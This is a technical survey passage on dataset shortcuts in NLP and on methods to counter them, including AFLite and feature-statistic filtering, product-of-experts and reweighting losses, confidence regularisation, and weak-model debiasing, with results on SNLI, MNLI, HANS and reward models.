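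Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 problems to fine-tune RoBERTa and filtered the other 47,000 with AFLite, which removed up to 500 per round and kept 12,282. AFLite sometimes removed only one problem of a pair, so about a third of the remaining problems have no partner, and the words they shared with their partners can become cues again.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test problems, compared with 94.0% for people, after training on 40,938 problems, most of which AFLite had rejected. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training problems, it did no better than guessing, but with 10,234 problems from the full collection, it scored 74.7%. Filtering therefore produced a hard test but not a useful training set on its own, so each use needs separate evidence.

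### Accuracy on filtered test sets

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI three times, with embeddings from a different model each time. They trained and tested each model on the same version of the data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Tested | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
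| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Filtering with RoBERTa reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the fall in RoBERTa's score, since the model still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 pairs chosen at random. Repeated rounds of filtering also contributed to the fall. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of pairs in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs.

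The results were similar on other datasets. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

The table partly supports the objection that a filtered test is hard only for the model that did the filtering. RoBERTa lost 30 points on the set filtered with its own embeddings and about 14 on the one filtered with ESIM's. But ESIM lost even more than RoBERTa did on the RoBERTa-filtered set, and the three models kept the same order on every version, so the difficulty is not specific to one model.

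The filter also removes valid easy examples, which is a more serious problem. "A man smiles" follows from the sentence about the man in the green apron, and a model that gets it right may have understood both sentences. People's accuracy fell by about ten points, so the remaining pairs are harder or have less reliable labels. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard genuinely easy examples. RoBERTa's score of 62.6% is therefore useful for comparing it with other models, but it does not estimate how often RoBERTa would be right on ordinary pairs without its shortcuts.

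### Training on filtered data

For training, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI less strictly and kept 182,000 pairs. They trained RoBERTa separately on these pairs, on a random 182,000 pairs and on all 550,000. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on the HANS pairs where the heuristic is wrong.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
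| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered third of the dataset gave better results than training on all of it, although AFLite was given no information about word overlap. The constituent result is uncertain because its standard deviation across runs was 15 points. All three columns also cover only non-entailed pairs, so part of the gain could come from the model answering "not entailed" more often.

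Results on other tests were mixed. Compared with training on all of SNLI, filtering raised accuracy on a set of logic problems from 57.8% to 58.7% but lowered it from 72.6% to 69.9% on problems about who did what to whom. Accuracy also fell, from 73.5% to 72.0%, on stress tests that add distracting words. The clearest gain among these tests was on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models. After further training on the first of its three rounds, the model first trained on filtered data scored 65.1%, compared with 58.5% for the one first trained on all of SNLI.

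Filtering worked less well on images. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models can do without the removed examples because they have already learned so much in pre-training.

An independent test of AFLite on language found little benefit. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to work out the order of events in a text in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*. Their test data included "conflict examples", which reverse the usual order, as when someone falls ill after seeing a doctor. On one dataset, AFLite left overall F1 almost unchanged (75.7 before, 75.8 after) and lowered F1 on the conflict examples from 73.6 to 72.3. On another, overall F1 fell from 70.8 to 64.3. Adding machine-written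 counterfactual stories did better on both datasets.

These experiments all filter data for classifiers, so they don't show whether AFLite would help when fine-tuning a large chat model. Instruction data usually has free-text answers, with no fixed label for a linear classifier to predict. Preference data has a label for which of two answers a person preferred, but filtering it would raise the same problem as on SNLI, because the better answer can be easy to recognise for good reasons.

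### Filtering by feature statistics

A developer who can list the suspicious features can filter examples without embeddings. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used the z-statistic from the work on competency problems to decide which examples to keep. Their list of features contained single words, pairs of adjacent words, hypothesis length, word overlap, and the prediction of a BERT model given only the hypothesis.

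The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it lists the features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects any new example that has both a listed feature and its linked label. Suppose "sleeping" occurs 900 times in the accepted pairs, 400 of them in contradictions. With three labels, chance would give 300, so the z-score is about 7. If that puts "sleeping" on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions containing the word but still accepts entailment and neutral pairs with it, unless they have a feature listed for their own label. The link between "sleeping" and contradiction then weakens as the dataset grows.

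Filtering alone would shrink the data, so Wu and colleagues also generated new pairs with GPT-2, fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI. GPT-2 reproduced the cues so often that the filter rejected about 85% of its SNLI pairs, so they trained it further to make the rejected patterns less likely. They also removed generated pairs when a RoBERTa model trained on the original data had low confidence in their labels. This caught many errors, but it could also discard correct pairs for which a shortcut RoBERTa relies on gives the wrong label.

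The table shows BERT's overall accuracy on HANS after training on versions of MNLI. The product-of-experts method trains the main model together with a weak model of the shortcut.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 67.7% | Not reported |

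The new pairs added about eight points with ordinary training and five with product of experts, so the gains from the two methods partly overlap. The five-point gain could be due to chance, because the product-of-experts scores come from single runs and the standard deviation for ordinary training on the same augmented data was almost six points. The new datasets are also nearly twice the size of MNLI, so some of the improvement may come from the additional text. For the larger RoBERTa, adding filtered pairs raised the score only from 75.7% to 78.7%.

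Filtering the original data lowered accuracy on examples similar to the training data. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.5% to 88.1% when Wu and colleagues filtered both the original and the new pairs, but was 90.7% when they kept all the originals.

Wu and colleagues list a HANS score of 59.6% for AFLite, which makes their own method look better, but this score is not comparable with the others they list. It is exactly the average of the three filtered scores that Le Bras and colleagues report for non-entailed pairs, while the other scores appear to cover both labels.

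### How far to balance a dataset

Both kinds of filter are based on the assumption that a dataset improves as its labels become harder to predict from simple features. Gardner and colleagues defend the strongest version of this idea, that no single word should predict the label in a language understanding task. They include even "amazing" in a film review, because a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse it. They accept that using "amazing" helps a system meant only to classify ordinary reviews. Disagreement over this idea is therefore partly about whether the goal is to understand language or to do well on typical text.

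Even so, they find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one feature. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, so removing the examples that reward this cue would remove nearly every use of the word. The model would have few examples left to learn how "nobody" affects an inference.

They also found some evidence for filtering. In the SNLI examples that another method had selected as ambiguous, far fewer words were detectably linked to a label than in a random sample of the same size. The selection had weakened mild cues as well as extreme ones, without using a list of words to look for.

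Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words does not go far enough and that balancing everything goes too far. Their example of the first problem is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| "very good" | Positive |
| "very bad" | Negative |
| "not good" | Negative |
| "not bad" | Positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so no word predicts the sentiment. But a model can memorise the four word pairs without learning how "not" changes the sentiment. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good".

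Balancing word pairs as well would require examples of "very good" labeled negative, and the other three pairs would need examples with the opposite label too, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text carries no information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful point exists between the two extremes, and whether a filter could find it.

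They add that some correlations are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. A dataset in which gifts please people only half the time would discourage a model from using this knowledge. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which a model should not fall back on even when it is uncertain.

These arguments apply most strongly to attempts to remove every correlation. Balancing word overlap in MNLI changes neither what the data implies about gifts nor the grammar that determines the right label. AFLite is riskier because it does not distinguish a shortcut from common knowledge, but its 0.75 threshold stops it long before the labels become unpredictable. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization.

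They also describe an arms race in which larger models soon do well on each filtered dataset. On WinoGrande, the best score rose from 79% to 90% within about two years. They attribute such gains to models exploiting subtler shortcuts, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this, since larger models may also have more common sense.

Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend using training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer, instead of balancing the data. They gave RoBERTa a sentence whose writer found, to their "great surprise", that a film was different from what they had expected. The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but RoBERTa classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence.

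They also suggest replacing large training sets with a few examples, or none, so that a model has less chance to learn the annotators' habits. This does not reliably work either, since Yuan and colleagues found that even three MNLI examples in a prompt can make a chat model rely on word overlap.

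## Training against a model of the shortcut

Instead of filtering the data, a developer can keep every example and change the loss. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) do this with the help of a second model that knows only the shortcut:

1. Train a bias-only model, a weak classifier that predicts the label from the cue alone, and freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the main model's probability for each label by the bias-only model's, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Compute the loss on these combined probabilities, but update only the main model.
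3. After training, discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

The method is called product of experts. For word overlap, the bias-only model was a linear classifier with five inputs. Three were whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, whether they form a subsequence of the premise, and what share of them the premise contains. The other two measured how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. The developer has to know the cue to build this classifier, but later methods use a weak general-purpose model instead.

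### Why the probabilities are multiplied

Split an example into the cue, x_b, and everything else, x_r. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x_b, x_r) ∝ P(y | x_r) × P(x_b | y, x_r).

Now assume that once the label y is known, the cue and the rest of the text are independent. The last factor becomes P(x_b | y), which is proportional to P(y | x_b)/P(y). This gives

P(y | x_b, x_r) ∝ P(y | x_r) × P(y | x_b) / P(y).

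The bias-only model estimates P(y | x_b). For the product to match the true label probabilities, the main model must supply the missing factor, P(y | x_r), the prediction from everything except the cue. This works without removing the cue from the text, which is usually impossible for a cue such as word overlap. When the labels are equally common, P(y) is the same for all of them and drops out.

### One training step

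Suppose every word of a hypothesis occurs in its premise, and the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The 0.90 is close to the actual rate in MNLI, where 89% of the pairs with full overlap are entailments. If the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a probability of one third, the combined probabilities are also 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

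Cross-entropy raises the correct label's logit, the score behind its probability, in proportion to 1 minus that label's current probability. It lowers every other label's logit in proportion to that label's probability. The product loss uses the combined probabilities for both changes instead of the main model's own.

| Correct label | Loss | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
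| Entailment | Ordinary | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Entailment | Product | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Neutral | Ordinary | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Neutral | Product | −0.90 | +0.95 | −0.05 |

An entailed pair now changes the main model very little, because the bias-only model already predicts its label, while a neutral pair changes the main model much more than before.

Across 100 such pairs, 90 of them entailed, the pulls on the entailment logit cancel out (90 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.90 = 0). With the ordinary loss, they add up to about +57. The debiased loss therefore doesn't train the main model to link full overlap with entailment, though the model can still learn from whatever distinguishes the 90 pairs from the 10.

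The pulls cancel only if the bias-only model's probabilities are right. If it gave entailment a probability of 0.98 on the same pairs, the total would be −8, and training would push the main model's probability for entailment below one third. With no other evidence, that probability would end up at about 0.08. The main model would have overcorrected, treating overlap as a sign that the premise does not entail the hypothesis. An underconfident bias-only model has the opposite effect and leaves part of the shortcut in place.

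### Reweighting

A simpler method uses the bias-only model just to weight the examples. Each example gets the weight 1 − b, where b is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. In the example above, an entailed pair gets a weight of 0.10 and any other pair 0.95. The 90 entailed pairs then have a total weight of 9 and the other ten 9.5, so entailment's share falls from 90% to 49%. The cue still predicts entailment, though much more weakly, and the 100 pairs now have a total weight of only 18.5.

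An example's weight has to depend on its correct label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name "product of experts" for a different loss, which down-weights an example whenever the bias-only model is confident, whether right or wrong. If the bias-only model sees only the cue, all examples with the same cue get the same weight, and the cue predicts their labels as well as before. In Mathew's experiment on SNLI, a small model's agreement with the bias-only model fell only from 49.9% to 45.0%.

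Clark and colleagues' form of reweighting has little effect when the bias-only model gives the correct label a similar probability on nearly every example. They showed this by adding artificial cues to MNLI. In the Indicator test, a token at the start of the hypothesis matched the correct label 80% of the time. In the Excluder test, it matched only 3% of the time, so it ruled one label out. With the Excluder cue, the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so the weights are almost equal and reweighting changes little. The product does not have this problem.

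The table shows accuracy in percent for a recurrent network, first with random tokens in the test and then with the same pattern as in training. The network in the bottom row was trained on random tokens, so it had no shortcut to learn.

| Loss | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
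| Product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Ordinary, random tokens in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

### When the product turns against the cue

The third test, Dependent, breaks the independence assumption. In 80% of the training examples, the first token indicates the correct label 90% of the time, and the hypothesis ends with "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the hypothesis ends with "1". The bias-only model receives only the first token, which indicates the correct label about 79% of the time overall.

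The main model also receives the last token, which indicates when the bias-only model is unreliable. When the hypothesis ends with "1", the bias-only model still strongly favours the label indicated by the first token, so the main model learns to correct the product by lowering its own probability for that label. It still does this when it runs alone and there is nothing to correct. Clark and colleagues found that, when the hypothesis ended with "1", the main model alone gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

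Something similar could happen with real text. About half of the MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks. The main model could learn that such a negation means the bias-only model is wrong, and lower the probability it gives to entailment more than the negation justifies.

Learned-mixin lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example. The combined probability becomes

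p̂ ∝ p × b^g(x),

where p and b are the two models' probabilities and g(x) is a number that the main model computes from the text. At g = 1 this is the ordinary product, and at g = 0 the bias-only model has no effect. A constraint keeps g from going below zero, so the main model cannot reverse the bias-only model's advice.

In the Dependent test, g was almost zero when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model no longer had to cancel anything, and it gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%.

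Because the main model can adjust g, it can set g near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, as in ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, proportional to the entropy of the rescaled bias-only probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. For the earlier bias-only probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy rises from 0.39 at g = 1 to 1.10, the maximum for three labels, at g = 0.

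### Question answering and the tuned penalty

The penalty made a large difference on Adversarial SQuAD, where the bias-only model scored each sentence by the words it shares with the question. Without the penalty, g averaged 0.13, and learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training on the passages with distractors (F1 of 42.3 and 42.5). With the penalty, g averaged 5.16 and F1 rose to 51.8, compared with 47.2 for the product. But both methods did worse than ordinary training on ordinary SQuAD, where F1 fell from 80.6 to 75.9 for learned-mixin with the penalty and to 78.6 for the product.

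A model can often guess the answer to a question about a picture from the type of question. On these questions, the product raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%, while learned-mixin reached 48.7% without the penalty and 52.1% with it. The typical answer is much more reliable for some questions than for others, and g was higher for questions where that answer was more likely to be right.

These results for the penalty are too optimistic, because Clark and colleagues chose its strength using the test sets. They had no separate data with a similar shift, and they call this an important caveat. The best strength ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments, so a developer cannot just copy a value from one task to another. They also used knowledge of the test to design the bias-only model in the SQuAD result, which ignored pronouns and numbers because the distractors never share these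 with the question. A version without this adjustment reached 48.3.

### Results on HANS

The main models tested on HANS were trained only on MNLI, so any improvement had to carry over to sentence patterns not in the training data. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over eight runs. The last two columns average the scores for the three heuristics.

| Loss | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
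|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 66.1 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

Reweighting, the simplest method, scored highest. Clark and colleagues noticed that scores varied a lot between runs and suspected that the more complex losses increased this variation.

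The gains from reweighting and the product are smaller than the rise on non-entailed pairs suggests. With the product, BERT got 45 points more of the non-entailed pairs right but 34 points fewer of the entailed ones. On the lexical overlap pairs, average accuracy over both labels fell from 72.7% to 67.5%, so BERT became worse at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. All of the improvement in average accuracy came from the subsequence and constituent pairs, where it rose by 12 and 9 points. Reweighting left the average on lexical overlap pairs at 72.7% and only moved errors from one label to the other.

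Part of this may come from how Clark and colleagues trained the bias-only model. They gave entailed and non-entailed pairs equal total weight, so the model should give entailment a probability of 50% when the overlap features provide no evidence, although only a third of MNLI pairs are entailments. The main model has to compensate in the product by halving its own odds of entailment. Dividing the bias-only probabilities by the label shares the bias-only model was trained on, as the derivation requires, would avoid the problem.

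### The cost on ordinary data

Some loss of accuracy on ordinary test data is unavoidable, because the shortcut usually works there. But training with the product also teaches the main model little about solving the easy examples without the shortcut, since they hardly affect its weights. Clark and colleagues compare this to training on a smaller dataset.

Accuracy on the original data does not always fall much. In one experiment, a question-answering model was trained without any questions about places and then tested on them. The shortcut was to rely on the kind of name that usually answers a question. Training with the product raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.4% on questions about places and from 59.3% to 60.0% on the original mix of questions.

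Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, argue that a model that understands sentences better should still get the easy ones right. They found that a BERT model trained with product of experts lost accuracy on MNLI largely on the examples the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back after training restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the failures on HANS.

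Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps those examples in play but asks for less certainty on them:

1. Train a teacher, a copy of BERT, in the ordinary way and record its probabilities for every training example.
2. Let β be the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to add up to 1.
3. Train a fresh copy of BERT to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

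Suppose the teacher gives an entailed pair a probability of 0.96 for entailment and 0.02 for each of the other two labels. If β is 0.90, the new targets are 0.42 for entailment and 0.29 for each of the others. The model still learns to prefer entailment, but with less confidence. For a neutral pair with full overlap, β is only 0.05, so a teacher probability of 0.96 for neutral becomes a target of 0.95. If 90 of every 100 pairs with full overlap are entailments, the average target for entailment across those pairs falls from 0.87 to 0.38, close to one third.

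A possible weakness is that the main model is never trained on the original labels. If the teacher relies on overlap and wrongly labels the neutral pair as entailment, the small β leaves that mistake almost unchanged, and the main model learns it. The method therefore needs a teacher that classifies most of the exceptions in its own training data correctly, even if only by memorising them.

Confidence regularisation raised the average HANS score over five runs from 61.1% with ordinary training to 69.1%, about the same as the product's 69.2%. The product lowered accuracy on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points, while confidence regularisation left it almost unchanged (84.7%, compared with 84.6% for ordinary training). Part of the HANS gain did not depend on the model of the shortcut, since training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities raised the score to 64.4%.

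Results were less favourable for other cues. On MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, ordinary training scored 76.8%, confidence regularisation 78.3% and the product 79.8%. The next table covers two further tasks. In FEVER, a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and the symmetric version makes cues in the claim's wording useless. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. PAWS contains question pairs that share most of their words but usually mean different things. For the last two columns, the scores are for duplicates and non-duplicates, in that order.

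| Training | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 | 88.4 / 92.5 | 96.9 / 9.8 |
| Product | 83.3 | 61.7 | 80.8 / 93.5 | 71.0 / 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 77.5 / 91.9 | 69.7 / 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | 85.0 / 91.5 | 91.0 / 19.8 |

On PAWS, confidence regularisation preserved accuracy on duplicates mainly by changing the model less. The model still labelled four out of five non-duplicates as duplicates. Utama and colleagues trace this to the amount of bias in QQP. The overlap features gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most QQP targets therefore ended up nearly uniform, and the model learned little from them.

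Adding examples that break the shortcut helped. When 2,500 PAWS pairs were added to the training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% overall on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training. Product of experts reached 93% on the non-duplicates but lost much of its accuracy on the duplicates. A developer who combines new data with a debiased loss should therefore retrain the bias-only model on the combined data and check both labels for overcorrection.

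### Checking whether both models use the same words

A bias-only model can correctly predict an example that the main model solves without relying on the shortcut. Down-weighting that example wastes useful training data. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, try to detect such cases by comparing which words most influence each model's prediction.

For each word, they multiply its embedding by the gradient of the model's output score, which estimates how strongly the word affects the prediction. The cosine similarity of the two models' lists, ρ, is near 1 if both rely on the same words. The loss is then a mixture:

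L = ρ* × L_product + α(1 − ρ*) × L_ordinary.

Here α is a fixed weight, and ρ* is ρ raised to the power q^β, where q is the combined probability of the correct label and β is a setting unrelated to the β above. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and α and β are both 1. If the two models together give the correct label a probability close to 1, ρ* stays close to 0.3 and the ordinary loss dominates, so the main model learns from the example in full. If q is 0.1, ρ* rises to 0.89 and the product loss dominates.

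The table shows BERT's accuracy over six runs. "Fixed mixture" combines the same two losses in constant proportions, without comparing words.

| Loss | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| Fixed mixture | 83.3 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 65.2 |
| Guided by word importance | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

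The guided loss matched the product on HANS and recovered almost half of the accuracy that the product lost on MNLI. Modarressi and colleagues describe this as maintaining performance on ordinary data, but MNLI accuracy still fell by almost two points. Most of the benefit comes from mixing in the ordinary loss. Comparing words added 1.5 points on HANS and 1.8 on symmetric FEVER, where the standard deviation was about two points. The product's FEVER scores were obtained with a different bias-only model, so they are not directly comparable with the two rows below.

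In the same experiments, Modarressi and colleagues reran earlier methods using the original authors' code and got scores that differed significantly from the published ones, so they list only their own reruns. Published results for any of these losses may therefore be unreliable.

### Tuning without the test set

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, consider tuning a more fundamental problem than lost accuracy. Because gains on challenge sets often come with losses on ordinary data, researchers can't use ordinary validation scores to choose the best setting. Instead, they tune on data in which the shortcut fails in the same way as in the test. A developer who doesn't know how the shortcut will fail after release doesn't have such data.

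Honda and colleagues' method trains on ordinary data without suppressing any cue. The classifier has several output modules, called experts, and a penalty encourages it to send different inputs to different experts. The aim is for the experts to rely on different features. When the cue may no longer work at test time, the method combines the experts' predictions pessimistically, to limit the damage if any one feature fails. The researchers can choose all the training settings on ordinary data, and they can skip the pessimistic step when the test data resembles the training data.

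A developer who prefers a product loss can at least tune and test on different kinds of examples. For word overlap, they could use HANS pairs with prepositional phrases to choose the penalty, then test on pairs with relative clauses. Confidence regularisation doesn't need this extra tuning because it adds no settings to those of ordinary training.

### Larger models

Free text has no fixed set of labels, so a product loss for a chat model would need a bias-only model that predicts each next word from the cue. The loss is easier to apply to reward models, because they learn from people's choices between two answers.

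In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a product of experts to stop a reward model from favouring long answers. They trained a main expert with 7 billion parameters together with a bias-only expert with 560 million, adding noise to the bias-only expert's input to obscure the content and leave mainly the length. They then used only the main expert to score answers while training a chat model on the rewards. One chat model's answers grew by 34% on average with an ordinary reward model and by 14% with the main expert. The bias-only expert still read the noisy text, so it may have learned useful evidence as well as length.

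Work on large models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the idea of modelling the shortcut but dropped the product of experts. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train a small network to predict a reward model's scores from answer length alone. They then penalise any correlation between the reward model's scores and those predictions by adding a term to its loss. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress neurons whose activity correlates with cues such as length. They do this at inference time, without changing how the model is trained.

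For models that generate answers, *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* describes a loss in which the model itself plays the part of the bias-only model. For each example, the model computes the loss on the correct answer three times: with the plain prompt (L₀), after a correct instruction about the task (L₊), and after an instruction to follow the shortcut (L₋). Training minimises

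L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ and γ are fixed weights. The minus sign makes the correct answer less likely when the prompt recommends the shortcut. The aim is to separate the answer from the shortcut, so that the model also relies on it less when the prompt contains neither instruction.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B chose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some cases included an early suggestion, which was correct in 70% of such cases in training but always wrong in the test. Accuracy on the misleading test cases was 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 43.7% when the training prompts included the correct instruction, and 45.2% with the new loss. On cases without a suggestion, the instruction lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 64.0%, while the new loss raised it to 68.2%. Even with the new loss, the model was 23 points less accurate when given a wrong suggestion than when given none.

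## Training when the shortcut cannot be written down

Sometimes a developer cannot list the features of a shortcut. They may know only that the model fails on certain texts, or suspect that other cues exist besides the one they have found. They can then replace the hand-built bias-only model with a weak general-purpose model, assuming that a model with little capacity or little training learns mostly shortcuts.

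*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) limited the weak model's capacity by using TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with 110 million for the main BERT model. Both models were trained on the same data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) instead used a full-sized BERT as the weak model and limited its training to three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples.

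### The procedure

1. Train the weak model with the ordinary loss, either a small model on all the data or a copy of the main model on a small sample.
2. Check that it does moderately well on ordinary examples and fails where a suspected cue misleads. TinyBERT scored 67% on MNLI, 99.8% on the entailed HANS pairs and 0.4% on the others.
3. Train the main model in a product of experts with the weak model, exactly as with a hand-built bias-only model.
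4. If accuracy on ordinary data falls too far, add the ordinary loss. Sanh and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.3, with 1.0 for the product loss.

Someone without a challenge set can use the rule that Utama and colleagues followed for step 2. They chose the sample size and number of passes so that the weak model classified 60% to 70% of unseen training examples correctly and gave more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. If the weak model's probabilities are close to even, the product loss is almost the same as the ordinary loss. After one pass over 5,000 examples, for instance, BERT usually gave its answer a probability of only about 0.4.

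A model that is right 65% of the time but almost always assigns more than 90% probability to its answer is badly overconfident, which can cause overcorrection. The results on duplicate questions fit this. With a briefly trained weak model, the product raised F1 on the non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.4, compared with 61.2 for a bias-only model built on word overlap. But F1 on ordinary duplicates in QQP fell from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 for the word-overlap model.

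### Whether weak models learn the shortcut

Utama and colleagues tested whether BERT learns shortcuts first by planting one in the MNLI training data. They added a number code representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, and varied how often the code matched the correct label. The table shows BERT's final accuracy with ordinary training.

| Share of codes that match the label | Original test | Code always right | Code always wrong |
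|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 78.5% |
| 70% | 83.9% | 92.8% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 97.1% | 61.7% |

Scores on the original test barely reflect BERT's growing reliance on the code. That reliance was far stronger early in training. Within 10,000 steps, accuracy reached 100% where the code was right and dropped almost to zero where it was wrong, and BERT learned to handle the exceptions only later. But a single digit is about the easiest cue a model could find, so models may not always learn real shortcuts first.

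To look for real cues, Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. Five shared words is a loose standard for long sentences, but the errors match the two best-known cues in MNLI.

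Briefly trained models also rely on these cues fairly consistently. Utama and colleagues trained ten of them with different samples and starting weights. The models scored 79% to 85% on pairs that can be solved from overlap features alone and 56% to 59% on the rest, with a similar gap for hypothesis-only cues. One run learned nothing and gave random predictions, which is a reason to check each weak model before using it.

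### Results on MNLI, HANS and SQuAD

The next table gives the results of Sanh and colleagues. "MNLI hard" contains pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The last two columns show F1 scores, and the others show accuracy in percent.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI hard | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary loss | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 88.7 | 54.0 |
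| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 | 41.1 | 16.0 |
| BERT, product | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 54.9 |
| BERT, product and ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 | 86.5 | 56.8 |

The product raised the HANS score over both labels from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding the ordinary loss kept most of that gain (67.9%) and recovered almost two of the three points the product had lost on MNLI.

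Accuracy on MNLI hard barely changed, even though many of TinyBERT's confident errors involved negation in the hypothesis. A weak model can therefore learn a cue without the main model noticeably improving on examples where that cue fails.

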